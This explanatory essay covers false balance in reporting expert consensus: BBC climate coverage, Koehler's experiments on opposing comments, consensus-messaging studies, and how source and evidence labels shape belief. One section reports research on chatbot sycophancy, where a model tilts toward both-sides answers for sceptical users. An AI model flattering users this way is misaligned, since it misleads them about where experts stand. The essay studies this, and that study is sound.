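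Jones suggested to Helen Boaden, the director of BBC News, that the scientists who first blamed bacteria for ulcers deserved a voice, but that someone who blamed demonic possession should be ignored. Boaden, who wanted to allow more views, replied that when she had reported on HIV in Africa, it had been legitimate to mention that some local people blamed witchcraft, because this was part of the story. Both could be right, because reporting that people believe in witchcraft is different from offering witchcraft as a rival explanation of the disease. An assistant can make the same distinction.

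The Trust accepted Jones's broad findings and added that avoiding false balance did not mean excluding critical opinion. In 2012 the Trust praised the BBC's "significant progress", but Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of ‘due weight’ in the BBC’s coverage* (2012) found programmes that still treated climate science as a contest. In one programme, two politicians who had come to discuss policy ended up debating the science of Arctic sea ice.

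In March 2014, Jones complained that the BBC was still making the same mistakes, according to Ponsford's *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’* (2014). A parliamentary committee went further and said that the BBC had "rejected" the review's conclusions, as Carbon Brief's *BBC climate coverage singled out for criticism by cross-party parliamentary committee* reports. In a further follow-up that July, the Trust again stressed that it was important to find out where scientists agree and make this clear to audiences. By then the BBC was running workshops on the problem for its reporters.

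### What readers conclude from a balanced article

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of news article: one with claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only claims against it, one with only claims for it, or one on an unrelated topic. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

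Readers may have drawn a sensible conclusion from a misleading article, because they had no other information about how many experts took each side. Koehler reports that other early experiments had mixed results. Corbett and Durfee found that readers thought the science less certain when an article mentioned studies with opposite results, but that comments from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In an experiment by Jensen and Hurley, a pair of conflicting articles made one issue seem more uncertain and another less uncertain.

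Koehler therefore told all his readers exactly how many experts were on each side, but showed only some of them a comment from each side. If the comments still changed what readers thought, it could not be because they lacked the count.

His first three studies used ten films from Metacritic, a website that combines critics' reviews into a score from 0 to 100. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided about the other five, which had mediocre scores. Readers saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received, but not its title, and then estimated its score. One group saw only these counts, while another also saw one excerpt each from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. In the third study, readers also had to rate each excerpt, so they could not skip it.

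Koehler measured how clearly each reader distinguished the good films from the mediocre ones. Because some people use more of a scale than others, he first divided each reader's estimates by the spread of those estimates. In all three studies, readers who saw the opposing excerpts distinguished the films less clearly.

| Film study | People recruited | Average gap in estimated score, counts only | Average gap, counts and opposing excerpts | Effect size (*d*) |
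|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 195 | 35.4 points | 34.3 points | 0.29 |
| Second | 300 | 33.2 points | 32.8 points | 0.35 |
| Third | 301 | 35.1 points | 30.5 points | 0.59 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Here it uses the rescaled estimates, so it isn't exactly proportional to the gaps in points. If the scores follow a bell curve and we pick one reader at random from each group, a *d* of 0.29 means that the reader who saw only the counts would distinguish the films more clearly about 58% of the time, and a *d* of 0.59 means about 66%. With no effect, it would be 50%.

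The effects are small to moderate, and in the first two studies the gap in points barely changed. Koehler excluded people whose estimates hardly distinguished the films, which may have removed some of the people the excerpts confused most.

The excerpts had a much larger effect on readers' general impressions. At the end of the third study, readers rated how much the critics had agreed across all the films. The average was 2.5 among those who had seen opposing excerpts and 3.6 among those who had seen only the counts, a difference of about one standard deviation. Some readers may have based their ratings on the excerpts, which always disagreed. But someone who regularly reads falsely balanced answers is in a similar position, and could come to believe that experts rarely agree about anything.

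### The carbon tax with and without Lazear

The last study used the four economic statements the Chicago panel had voted on. Each of the 393 readers saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some also saw a comment from each side. For the carbon tax, these readers saw Lazear's comment and one that called the matter "as clear as economics gets".

Koehler asked readers three questions to measure perceived consensus, meaning how much they thought the experts agreed. Readers rated the agreement on a seven-point scale, estimated the chance that two economists picked at random from the panel would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 similar economists would agree with the statement.

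A reader can work out the chance that two economists share an opinion from the percentages alone. For the carbon tax it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%, and for the minimum wage it is 0.38² + 0.27² + 0.36², or about 35%. The comments should not change either estimate, because the percentages already include the people who wrote them.

The comments nevertheless lowered perceived agreement, mainly on the two statements with high agreement, and made little difference on the other two. Readers who saw the comments were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on the high-agreement statements to guide government policy. The pattern was clear enough to rule out chance on two of the three questions, but not on the prediction about 20 more economists.

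Showing the percentages before the comments worked no better than showing them afterwards, so an assistant probably can't solve the problem just by putting the figures at the top of its answer. The order of the comments affected only readers' answers to the question about policy. Readers were more willing to let the experts' opinion guide policy when the supporter's comment came first (an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale) than when the opponent's came first (2.87).

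All the participants were Americans recruited online and paid 25 cents, and none of the topics was scientific. Koehler also chose subjects on which few people have strong opinions. On climate change, some readers might dismiss a dissenting expert, while others might welcome one who agreed with them. But Koehler gave readers the exact vote, which made the comments unusually easy to resist. Assistants rarely do that, so the effect of a falsely balanced answer could well be larger.

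### Why two comments can outweigh a vote

Koehler suggests four possible causes, the most familiar of which is selection neglect. He told readers that he had picked one comment from each side, but they may still have given Lazear's too much weight. In an earlier experiment, people who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard generalised from him to other guards, even though they knew he was unusually cruel.

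The comments, one from an economist in favour and one from an economist against, may also have led readers to picture two camps. When people divide the possibilities into two, their estimates tend to drift towards 50% for each. A reader who does this may not move all the way to 93%, even when they can see the figure.

Alternatively, readers may have sensed a conflict and become less sure of everything. In an earlier study of legal cases, people who saw both sides' arguments made more accurate predictions than people who saw only one side's, but were less confident in them. Readers who feel unsure may avoid extreme answers even when the right answer is extreme, as it is on the carbon tax.

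Finally, the comments may have diluted the percentages. People tend to make less extreme judgements when they get useless information along with useful information. Two comments that seemed to cancel out would have been useless to readers, but could still have weakened the effect of the vote.

Koehler considers dilution less likely than the other explanations because of another group in the second film study. These readers saw two excerpts from typical reviews, which added little to the counts, and the excerpts did not blur their estimates in the same way. But this is weak evidence against dilution, because the group's results fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either. Dilution could still explain part of the effect.

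Changing what readers see could help distinguish the remaining causes. If readers picture two camps, it should help to show comments in proportion to the vote, such as nine from supporters and one from an opponent. If a sense of conflict is the cause, it should help to remind them that someone deliberately chose experts who disagree. Koehler did not test these predictions, and he thinks several causes probably operate together.

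### Whether language models produce false balance

Language models can produce false balance because they sometimes tell users what they seem to want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. A model might state the consensus on climate change clearly to a neutral user but tell a sceptic that there are two sides. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models for this and found that none of them shifted to false balance.

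Cheon tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts were about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon kept the question the same while making the user neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 answers.

A judge scored each answer for false balance from 0 to 3. The scores stayed close to zero whatever the user's attitude. Because such a coarse scale can miss small changes, Cheon also measured how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides as comparable. To check these counts, an independent judge compared pairs of answers to the same question and chose the one that asserted the consensus more strongly.

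On climate change, Llama used assertive phrases nearly three times as often with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one (a rate of 0.185 compared with 0.066). Its rates of hedging and false balance did not change reliably. Qwen's rate of assertive phrases rose by 0.054 while its tone softened, and Mistral's rate hardly changed. A user who was merely concerned had almost no effect on any of the models.

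In the paired comparisons, the judge chose Llama's answer to the sceptic as the more assertive one 63.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The answers to the sceptic were therefore somewhat firmer, but not three times as firm. Part of the increase may also be reasonable, since what scientists agree on is more relevant to a doubtful question.

Llama was less steady on vaccine myths, where its rate of assertion fell by 0.050 when the user was strongly sceptical. Over five increasingly sceptical turns about climate change, Llama stated facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. Its average hardly moved, which hid both changes. Cheon used only a modest number of questions for this test, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

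The paper's title refers mainly to Mistral. Cheon trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheon concludes that Mistral's answers stayed the same because the model barely detected the scepticism. But Mistral's answers did become firmer over five turns, which suggests that it did detect some of the scepticism.

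Results from three models are enough to refute the claim that language models always retreat to false balance when a user has doubts, but they can't show how often models do so. The three models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Cheon leaves open whether larger commercial models behave the same way. The experiment tested how models respond to pressure from the user, not how they handle opinions found on the web, where an assistant can easily pick up one supporter and one opponent. A researcher could use Koehler's four statements to test this by giving an assistant the panel's votes and comments, asking what economists think, and checking whether it gives dissenters much less space on the carbon tax than on the minimum wage.

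In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) describe how they posed as a "casually curious" user in November 2024 and asked several consumer chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. Grok-2 Mini used both-sides rhetoric in both its standard mode and a "Fun Mode" meant to be edgy. Safeguards differed markedly between chatbots and between theories, and companies seemed to have paid particular attention to racism and to national traumas such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

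The choice of subjects may explain some of the difference from Cheon's results. Climate change, vaccines and evolution have large mainstream literatures, while four of the conspiracy theories concerned recent news, where the chatbots had little to draw on. All the chatbots have changed since then. Some of the questions, such as why people think the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump was staged, also cannot be answered without describing the theory. Describing it is false balance only if the answer treats it as a serious rival to the established account.

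## Saying where most experts stand

In Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (2005), Sharon Dunwoody, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, suggested that news reporters avoid false balance by keeping both views and saying which one most of the evidence and most experts support. If an assistant did this for the carbon tax, the user would still hear Lazear's point about feasibility, which would be lost if the assistant left out his objection.

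Dunwoody had some sympathy for balance and objectivity, because reporters can rarely tell who is right. Objectivity here means reproducing each claim accurately. But news coverage makes a claim seem important, even to specialists. In one study, medical papers covered by the New York Times later received almost 75% more citations than matched papers it didn't cover. And when reporters use balance to suggest that the truth is somewhere among the claims, readers tend to conclude that nobody knows what is true.

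Weight-of-evidence reporting requires the reporter to find out what most experts think, not to decide who is right. Dunwoody's example was a 2005 article in *Science* by Richard Kerr about whether melting polar ice could shut down the ocean circulation that helps keep Europe warm. Kerr included scientists who considered a shutdown a major concern, but made clear that most of the experts thought other catastrophes more likely. Dunwoody added that the experts' view might change.

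### Adding a statement to a balanced account

Dunwoody and her colleagues later tested the idea in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* (Kohl, Kim and colleagues, 2016). They found that showing how experts were divided among competing claims reduced the uncertainty that conflicting claims can create.

The form of the statement matters. In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues (2015) on false balance about vaccines and autism, described by Koehler, figures on expert opinion did more to protect readers' beliefs when they came with a photograph of one or more scientists who held the majority view. Koehler also cites Kortenkamp and Basten, whose results suggest that a vague description of a dissenter, such as "one of the few who disagrees", does not fully undo the effect of false balance.

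*Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) compared statements with and without numbers in a national sample of American adults. The numbers raised people's estimates of agreement among climate scientists, which is unsurprising because "most scientists" could mean 55% or 97%.

*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. Perceived consensus fell whether participants saw a contrarian view alone or paired with the consensus view. But it did not fall among participants who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, and their beliefs and perceptions improved.

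The contrarian's expertise didn't affect the amount of damage. An assistant therefore can't rely on readers to discount an untrained dissenter, even if it describes that person accurately. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp suggests one reason is that people tend to believe whatever they can easily recall, and a claim is easier to recall once they have met it. He is more optimistic about reminding people of the consensus, saying that they "take that up and they use it".

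### Why Koehler's readers did worse

In Koehler's study, readers saw exactly how the economists had voted, but reading two opposing comments still made the economists seem more divided. In Imundo and Rapp's study, a single statement of where most experts stood was enough to correct readers' impression that experts were divided. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

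A statement of where most experts stand may work better if it arrives separately, after the arguments, than as a table below them. Imundo and Rapp put the statement last, which could explain their result. Koehler also put the percentages after the comments for some of his readers, and it didn't help, but he showed everything on one screen with the questions, so readers could look back at any part.

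The format may matter more. Readers of a table of percentages have to work out what the vote implies about the two comments, whereas a written statement can make it explicit that one view is the consensus. The topics also differ. Most Americans have heard arguments about climate change, so a statement may remind them of something they half know, but few would have had any idea what economists think about carbon taxes and fuel-economy rules.

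Both studies measured how much readers thought experts agreed, but their standards for success differed. Koehler tested whether readers could tell questions with high agreement from those with low agreement. Imundo and Rapp studied a single subject on which agreement is very high, so anything that made scientists seem more united counted as an improvement. A statement that made readers overestimate agreement on every subject would therefore have counted as a success in their experiments but not in Koehler's.

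Both results could be right, since the most important difference between the studies may be what they compared. All of Koehler's readers saw the vote, so he measured how much the comments weakened its effect. Imundo and Rapp measured how much a statement could restore after a contrarian view. In an invented example, people who read nothing think 70% of climate scientists agree, those who read only a statement think 90% do, and those who read the statement and a contrarian view think 82% do. The statement more than makes up for the contrarian view, but the contrarian view still lowers the estimate by 8 points.

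Imundo and Rapp's result is a good reason for an assistant to say where most experts stand when it quotes a dissenter. If the assistant is already reporting the vote, Koehler's result is a reason to consider whether the dissenter's comment tells the user enough to be worth quoting.

### Showing experts in proportion

Koehler's idea of showing comments in proportion to the vote would be hard to follow exactly in a short answer. The carbon tax vote was 93% to 2%, so the answer would need about 46 supporters for every opponent. With only ten comments, strict proportion would leave Lazear out, while including nine supporters and one opponent would show dissent at five times its real level.

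Nobody seems to have tested Koehler's exact proposal, but two studies come close. In three experiments by Schmid and colleagues, a total of 887 people, mostly students at German universities, read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it. They then watched a mock television discussion in which vaccine deniers questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of health authorities. Some saw three vaccine advocates and three deniers, and others saw five advocates and one denier.

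The discussion made people less favourable to the vaccine, and having advocates outnumber the denier did not reliably reduce this effect. In the first two experiments, only one guest from each side spoke. In the third, all the guests spoke, but the advocates divided the same arguments among themselves, and the result was no better. At least 80% of the participants who were asked could recall exactly how many advocates there were, so most had not overlooked the numbers.

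Yousif and colleagues found that a majority smaller than five to one, four articles against one, did change readers' opinions about the Japanese economy. The results may differ because their readers got more material from the majority, while Schmid and colleagues kept the amount of argument the same. Schmid and colleagues also measured attitudes to the vaccine, not perceived consensus, so outnumbering the denier might have changed what people thought experts believed without changing what they thought of the vaccine.

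*The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels* (Harris, Sildmäe and colleagues, 2018) measured perceived consensus. It drew on gambling research showing that people usually give small probabilities too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn them from experience. Readers told that 97% of climate scientists agree may therefore give the other 3% too much weight. To let people experience the agreement, the researchers showed some participants ten sets of ten silhouettes, with each silhouette representing an expert who agreed or disagreed. Other participants read the percentage in a sentence attributed to either a professor or a newspaper columnist.

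Among 161 British participants, the silhouettes worked no better than the sentence. Among 300 Americans, they raised perceived consensus more than the sentence did, but had no reliable extra effect on belief. The British participants had less room to improve because they began with an average estimate of 80% for climate change, and even the columnist's sentence raised it to 92%. The silhouettes also took longer to look at, which could explain some of their advantage with the Americans. Whether the sentence came from the professor or the columnist made no detectable difference.

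### Warning readers and answering the dissenter

In their last two experiments, Schmid and colleagues also briefly explained false balance to some viewers before the discussion. They told these viewers that they might encounter false balance, but not whether this discussion was an example. In some versions, an advocate also answered the denier's claims. The table shows the percentage of the variation in how much people changed their minds that each measure accounted for, setting the other measures aside. Each cell gives the figure from the second experiment, then the figure from the third.

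| Measure | Attitude to the vaccine | Intention to get it | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advocate answers the denier | 5.9%, 11.6% | 7.8%, 12.9% | 10.8%, 15.4% |
| A warning about false balance | 1.9%, 0.3% | 3.7%, 1.8% | 2.7%, 2.2% |
| Five advocates and one denier instead of three of each | 0.1%, 0.5% | under 0.1%, 0.6% | 0.4%, 0.2% |

The warning had a small effect on intentions and confidence in both experiments, but its effect on attitudes was clear only in the first. Answering the denier had a much larger effect. The warning helped about as much whether or not an advocate answered, so an assistant could give the warning and answer the denier.

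The warning worked better than the Flemish reporter's remark that street interviews were "non-representative", perhaps because it explained how balance can mislead. Unlike a weight-of-evidence statement, it gave no information about where experts stood. But students may be unusually good at applying such an explanation, and some may have guessed what the researchers wanted.

### From perceived consensus to belief

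A reader can learn that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming and still think they are wrong. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading one statement about the consensus raised people's perception of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the facts by only 0.12.

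A randomly chosen reader of the statement would give a higher estimate of expert agreement than a randomly chosen non-reader about 65% of the time. The reader would report stronger belief in the facts about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The effect on perceived consensus varied widely between experiments, while the effect on belief was small but consistent. Both effects were smaller in the few experiments whose researchers had published their plans in advance, at 0.36 for perceived consensus and 0.08 for belief. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few of these experiments, but the lower figures may be safer to rely on.

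The small effect on belief helps explain why single experiments disagree. Rode and colleagues (2021) report that some researchers find that consensus messages increase belief in global warming, while others find no effect. A simple experiment needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12. With 100 in each group, it would detect the effect only about one time in seven.

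The meta-analysis also left out experiments in which participants read misinformation along with the consensus statement, so its figures describe the effect of the statement alone. Imundo and Rapp's experiments are closer to what happens when an assistant relays a fringe view beside the statement.

Most earlier research took place in the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) included 10,527 people on six continents. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88% agree that it is a crisis, and a control group read neither message. The table gives the effects of the 97% message in standard deviations.

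| Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the belief | 0.01 to 0.11 for the smallest, 0.04 to 0.15 for the largest |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found | |

Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. The pattern closely matches the meta-analysis, but the samples did not represent their countries. About two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, more than 80% lived in cities, and the number of participants per country ranged from 634 in Germany to nine in Lebanon.

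Some people may not change their beliefs because they don't see why agreement among scientists matters. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) taught more than 1,500 American adults with false beliefs why a consensus is informative and how to recognise one, then gave them an article that reported a consensus. The lesson and article together corrected more false beliefs about genetically engineered food than reporting the consensus alone, but the lesson did not seem to help with climate change.

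A small effect on belief is less of a problem for an assistant than for a campaign meant to persuade people. An assistant that reports expert opinion has largely succeeded if the user ends up with an accurate idea of what experts think. Someone who knows that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and still doubts them, is better informed than someone who thinks they are evenly split.

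### Readers who resist the message

People may reject a consensus that conflicts with their politics. They may also resist a view when they feel pushed towards it, a response psychologists call reactance. If so, a statement meant to inform sceptics could make them more sceptical.

There is some evidence that the effect of consensus messages varies by country. Harris and colleagues cite a study by Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) in which a consensus message widened the gap in climate scepticism between American supporters and opponents of free markets. Among Australians, a similar message almost eliminated the gap. In Harris and colleagues' own British sample, supporters of free markets were more sceptical than other participants before they read the message, but not reliably so afterwards. In their American sample, the link between market views and scepticism hardly changed.

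The larger studies give less support to this objection. Većkalov and colleagues found that their message raised perceived consensus more among people with low trust in climate scientists, the opposite of what they had predicted, and also more among people with right-leaning views. This is probably partly because these groups had underestimated the consensus more. In *COVID-19 vaccine skeptics are persuaded by pro-vaccine expert consensus messaging*, Białek, Meyers and colleagues (2023) likewise found that sceptics could change their minds.

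Reactance can also occur without cancelling the benefit of a message. Rode and colleagues (2022) discuss a study by Ma and colleagues, who found that reactance to a consensus message reduced support for climate policy. But the message might also have affected support in other ways, such as by informing the same readers it annoyed. Ma and colleagues did not establish the total effect, which is what matters.

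Kahan, who studies how people's identities shape their views of science, objects more broadly that the effects of a single message may not last outside the laboratory, where people hear competing messages and interpret them in ways that suit their group. According to Harris and colleagues, he has also argued that American public opinion did not move towards accepting human-caused climate change between 2003 and 2013, even though researchers published six studies of the consensus in that time.

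Harris and colleagues reply that acceptance has risen since 2010. Neither trend is strong evidence, because many other things affect public opinion over a decade. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) reports a more direct test. Research assistants read a script to 158 Americans on their doorsteps, and the conversations changed some beliefs. The setting was more realistic than an online survey, but the sample was small, and talking with a stranger is still quite unlike reading an assistant's answer.

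### Support for policy

The link from consensus to policy is weaker still. Researchers who expect such a link often use the gateway belief model. In this model, a more accurate idea of the scientific consensus leads to small changes in people's beliefs and worries about climate change, which together increase their support for public action. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the process also ran in reverse. Brief exposure to misinformation lowered perceived consensus, and belief and support tended to fall with it.

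*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that consensus messages increased support for public action indirectly, by raising perceived consensus, which strengthened belief, which in turn raised support. This is compatible with Većkalov and colleagues not finding a direct effect, because an effect that passes through several steps can be small. For example, if a message raises perceived consensus by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived consensus raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises support by 0.5, then the message raises support by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.05 standard deviations.

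These numbers are illustrative, but they show how quickly an effect can shrink. A simple experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 directly. Većkalov and colleagues had roughly 3,500. The calculation through intermediate steps can detect smaller effects, but it also assumes that differences in belief cause the differences in support for action. Researchers randomly assign the message, not the beliefs, so people who believe more in climate change may support action partly for other reasons, such as their politics.

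*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six increased general support for climate policy, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The message about the scientific consensus raised belief in climate change most, by about three percentage points. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, that message also warned readers about fake debates, so the consensus alone may not explain the whole increase.

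None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes, and the message that raised belief the most reduced them by about four percentage points. That would be a serious drawback for a charity's appeal, but it matters much less for an assistant whose user only asked what scientists think.

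## Source labels, citations and what people believe

A reader who knows where most experts stand may still not know where a particular claim came from. A provenance label is any notice that supplies this information. There are four main kinds:

- A source label names whoever made the claim, such as "Edward Lazear, Stanford". A citation is a source label, usually with a link.
- A reliability label rates the source. NewsGuard's score out of 100 is one example, and a warning that a site is partisan is another.
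- An evidence label rates the research behind the claim, for example as "low quality".
- An authorship label shows whether an AI wrote the text.

One kind can't replace another. A reliable newspaper may accurately report a weak study, and a page written by an AI may be correct.

### How far a label should move belief

A claim should change a reader's mind more when it comes from a source that is seldom wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the local hospital will close its maternity ward, and then sees a report that it will. If the report is in a newspaper that gets 95% of such yes-or-no questions right, the newspaper is 19 times (0.95 / 0.05) as likely to report a closure if the ward will close as if it won't. The reader should multiply the odds of a closure by 19, from 0.25 to 4.75, which gives a probability of 83%. A report from a blog that is right only 60% of the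 time multiplies the odds by 1.5, which gives 27%.

The next table adds a second case, in which the reader already thought a closure was 90% likely. It also includes a reader who sees the report without a label and thinks the newspaper and the blog are equally likely to have published it.

| Source of the report | Belief if the reader started at 20% | Belief if the reader started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
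| Newspaper, right 95% of the time | 83% | 99% |
| Blog, right 60% of the time | 27% | 93% |
| No label, could be either | 46% | 97% |

A label matters most when the claim is surprising. Whether the report came from the newspaper or the blog makes a difference of 56 percentage points in the belief of the reader who started at 20%, but only about six for the reader who started at 90%. A useful label should also be able to raise or lower belief. The first reader is at 46% after reading the unlabelled report, and should become more confident on learning that it came from the newspaper and less confident on learning that it came from the blog.

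To find out whether a label helps, researchers can compare how much people believe true claims with how much they believe false ones. Suppose people rate true claims 70 out of 100 on average and false ones 40. A label that lowers these ratings to 60 and 30 has made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false, because the gap is still 30 points. Lower trust overall can be an improvement if people were too trusting before, but researchers can't show this unless they also measure what people ought to believe.

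### Remembering the claim and forgetting the source

Readers pay attention to who is speaking, at least at first. For *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave people articles that argued for a position, and varied whether the source was trustworthy. Readers initially discounted the articles from untrustworthy sources. Four weeks later, according to Macmillan's textbook summary *The Sleeper Effect*, the source's credibility no longer mattered.

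Hovland and Weiss concluded that people had come to separate the content from its source. Psychologists call the result the sleeper effect, in which a message from a poor source becomes more persuasive over time. This is at least partly rational, because someone who remembers the report about the maternity ward but has forgotten that it came from the blog is in the same position as a reader who never saw a label, and should move from 27% to 46%. Any mistake lies in forgetting the source while remembering the claim.

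A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín found that this effect was stronger when people learned the reason for doubt after reading the message than when they learned it beforehand. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Readers who already know that a source is unreliable can allow for this while they form a picture of what happened, but those who find out later have to remember the warning separately, and its connection with the picture weakens. This is a good reason for an assistant to name a doubtful source before giving its claim.

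Warnings can wear off in the same way. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings about fake news helped only briefly, and it points out that a friend might later send the same article without the warning. Similarly, a user who repeats an assistant's answer may well leave out the source. One explanation in *The Trajectory of Truth* for why repeated statements seem truer is that people who forget where they came across a statement may credit it to a better source.

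### Publishers' names

The name of a publisher seems to do little to help people judge headlines. *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes an experiment in which 562 Americans saw 24 published headlines, half true and half false, formatted as Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web address in small grey text, and a third also saw a large banner with its logo. The gap between the ratings of true and false headlines was about the same in all three groups. The banner also made no difference in a second experiment with 1,845 people.

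Dias and colleagues think that people learned little from the publishers' names that they couldn't already guess from the headlines. Headlines from trusted publishers usually seemed plausible even without the name, and headlines from distrusted ones usually didn't. Across the original 24 headlines, the correlation between trust in the publisher and the plausibility of the headline was 0.73. It was lower, at 0.53 and 0.43, in two studies of 600 headlines from 60 publishers.

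Publishers' names should therefore matter only when the publisher's credibility doesn't match the headline's plausibility. In a further experiment with 2,007 people, naming a mainstream publisher raised belief in implausible headlines, and naming a hyperpartisan or fake-news site lowered belief in plausible ones. The names hardly affected belief when credibility and plausibility matched.

Naming a distrusted site could do more harm than good. Dias and colleagues fact-checked the 120 headlines from distrusted sites that people had found plausible. Of these, 65 were entirely true, 34 contained some falsehood, and the researchers could not settle the other 21. Naming the site would therefore have lowered belief in more true headlines than false ones. Readers had some reason for doubt, since a third of the headlines with a clear verdict contained a falsehood, but they were using the site's general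 reputation to judge claims that were mostly true. Naming a good newspaper can correct the opposite error, disbelieving a true but surprising headline, but that error was less common in this set because trusted publishers had few implausible headlines.

The results may not apply to an assistant that cites an unfamiliar site, because the researchers chose many widely shared publishers. A publisher's name helps readers only if they know something about the publisher. Most readers would probably take "Kalamazoo Beacon" for a respectable local paper, so the name alone might hide the problem more than reveal it.

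### Ratings in the browser

Ratings should help readers judge sites they know nothing about. Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested NewsGuard's ratings in a field trial in the early summer of 2020 (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, 2022). They asked randomly chosen Americans to install a browser extension that put a shield next to links in search results and social media feeds. The shield was green if the site scored at least 60 out of 100 and red if it scored less. In all, 3,337 people completed the study's two surveys, and 968 of them also shared records of the sites they visited.

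After three to four weeks, the extension had not measurably changed how much reliable or unreliable news people read, and it had no effect on their trust in the media. Participants also judged ten widely shared statements about the Black Lives Matter movement and COVID-19, four of them true and six false. The ratings did not change belief in either kind, so there was no sign that they helped people tell true from false.

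One reason is that most people had little to gain. More than 65% of those whose browsing the researchers tracked had visited no unreliable news sites in the weeks before the trial. Many also had few chances to see the shields in search results, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The statements in the survey didn't come with shields, so Aslett and colleagues tested whether people had learned something general from the ratings, not whether a rating next to a claim helps someone judge it. An assistant could put the rating in its answer, where the reader would be much more likely to see it.

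The tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets may have benefited. The average reliability of the news they read rose by about 5% during the trial and 9% in the two weeks after it, when the shields no longer showed ratings. One possible explanation is that people had learned which sites to avoid. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and it involves only about a hundred people.

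### How strong the evidence is

Even a reliable source often has to use weak evidence. In June 2020, the *Lancet* published an infographic on ways to prevent COVID-19 that rated the certainty of the evidence for each one, and the rating for eye protection was "low". Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the infographic for two randomised trials with 2,140 Americans, reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*. Their version showed a 16% chance of infection or transmission without eye protection and 5.5% with it.

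In the first trial, the researchers changed only the label. People who read that the evidence was of high quality or certainty rated their trust in the information at 4.74 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.11 for those who read that it was low. People who saw the high label also thought eye protection was more effective and were more willing to wear it. People reacted similarly to "quality" and "certainty" but found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

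The second trial added a group that saw no label.

| Label | Trust in the information (1–7) | Perceived effectiveness of eye protection (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| High quality of evidence | 4.68 | 4.65 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Low quality of evidence | 4.07 | 4.11 |

The "low" label reduced trust by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no label, while the "high" label made no reliable difference. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. That is slightly too strong, since average trust without a label was about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high", and the remaining gap may be real. They also suggest that people may instead assume the evidence is neither good nor bad, but react more strongly to bad news about it than to good news. In either case, an assistant that doesn't say that evidence is weak will probably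 make it seem stronger than it is.

The trials can't show whether evidence labels help people separate good claims from bad, because everyone read about the same claim. But people's trust moved in the right direction, and the label gave them information they couldn't get from the percentages. The *Lancet* had also rated the evidence for eye protection "low", so readers who trusted the figures less were probably better informed.

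Some public health officials might still prefer to omit the label, because it could make people less likely to follow advice. In the first trial, people who saw "low" were less willing to wear eye protection than those who saw "high", but the second trial found no reliable difference. Schneider and colleagues consider the ethical case for disclosure clear when the information is meant to help someone make their own medical decision. People who ask an assistant a health question are usually making such a decision.

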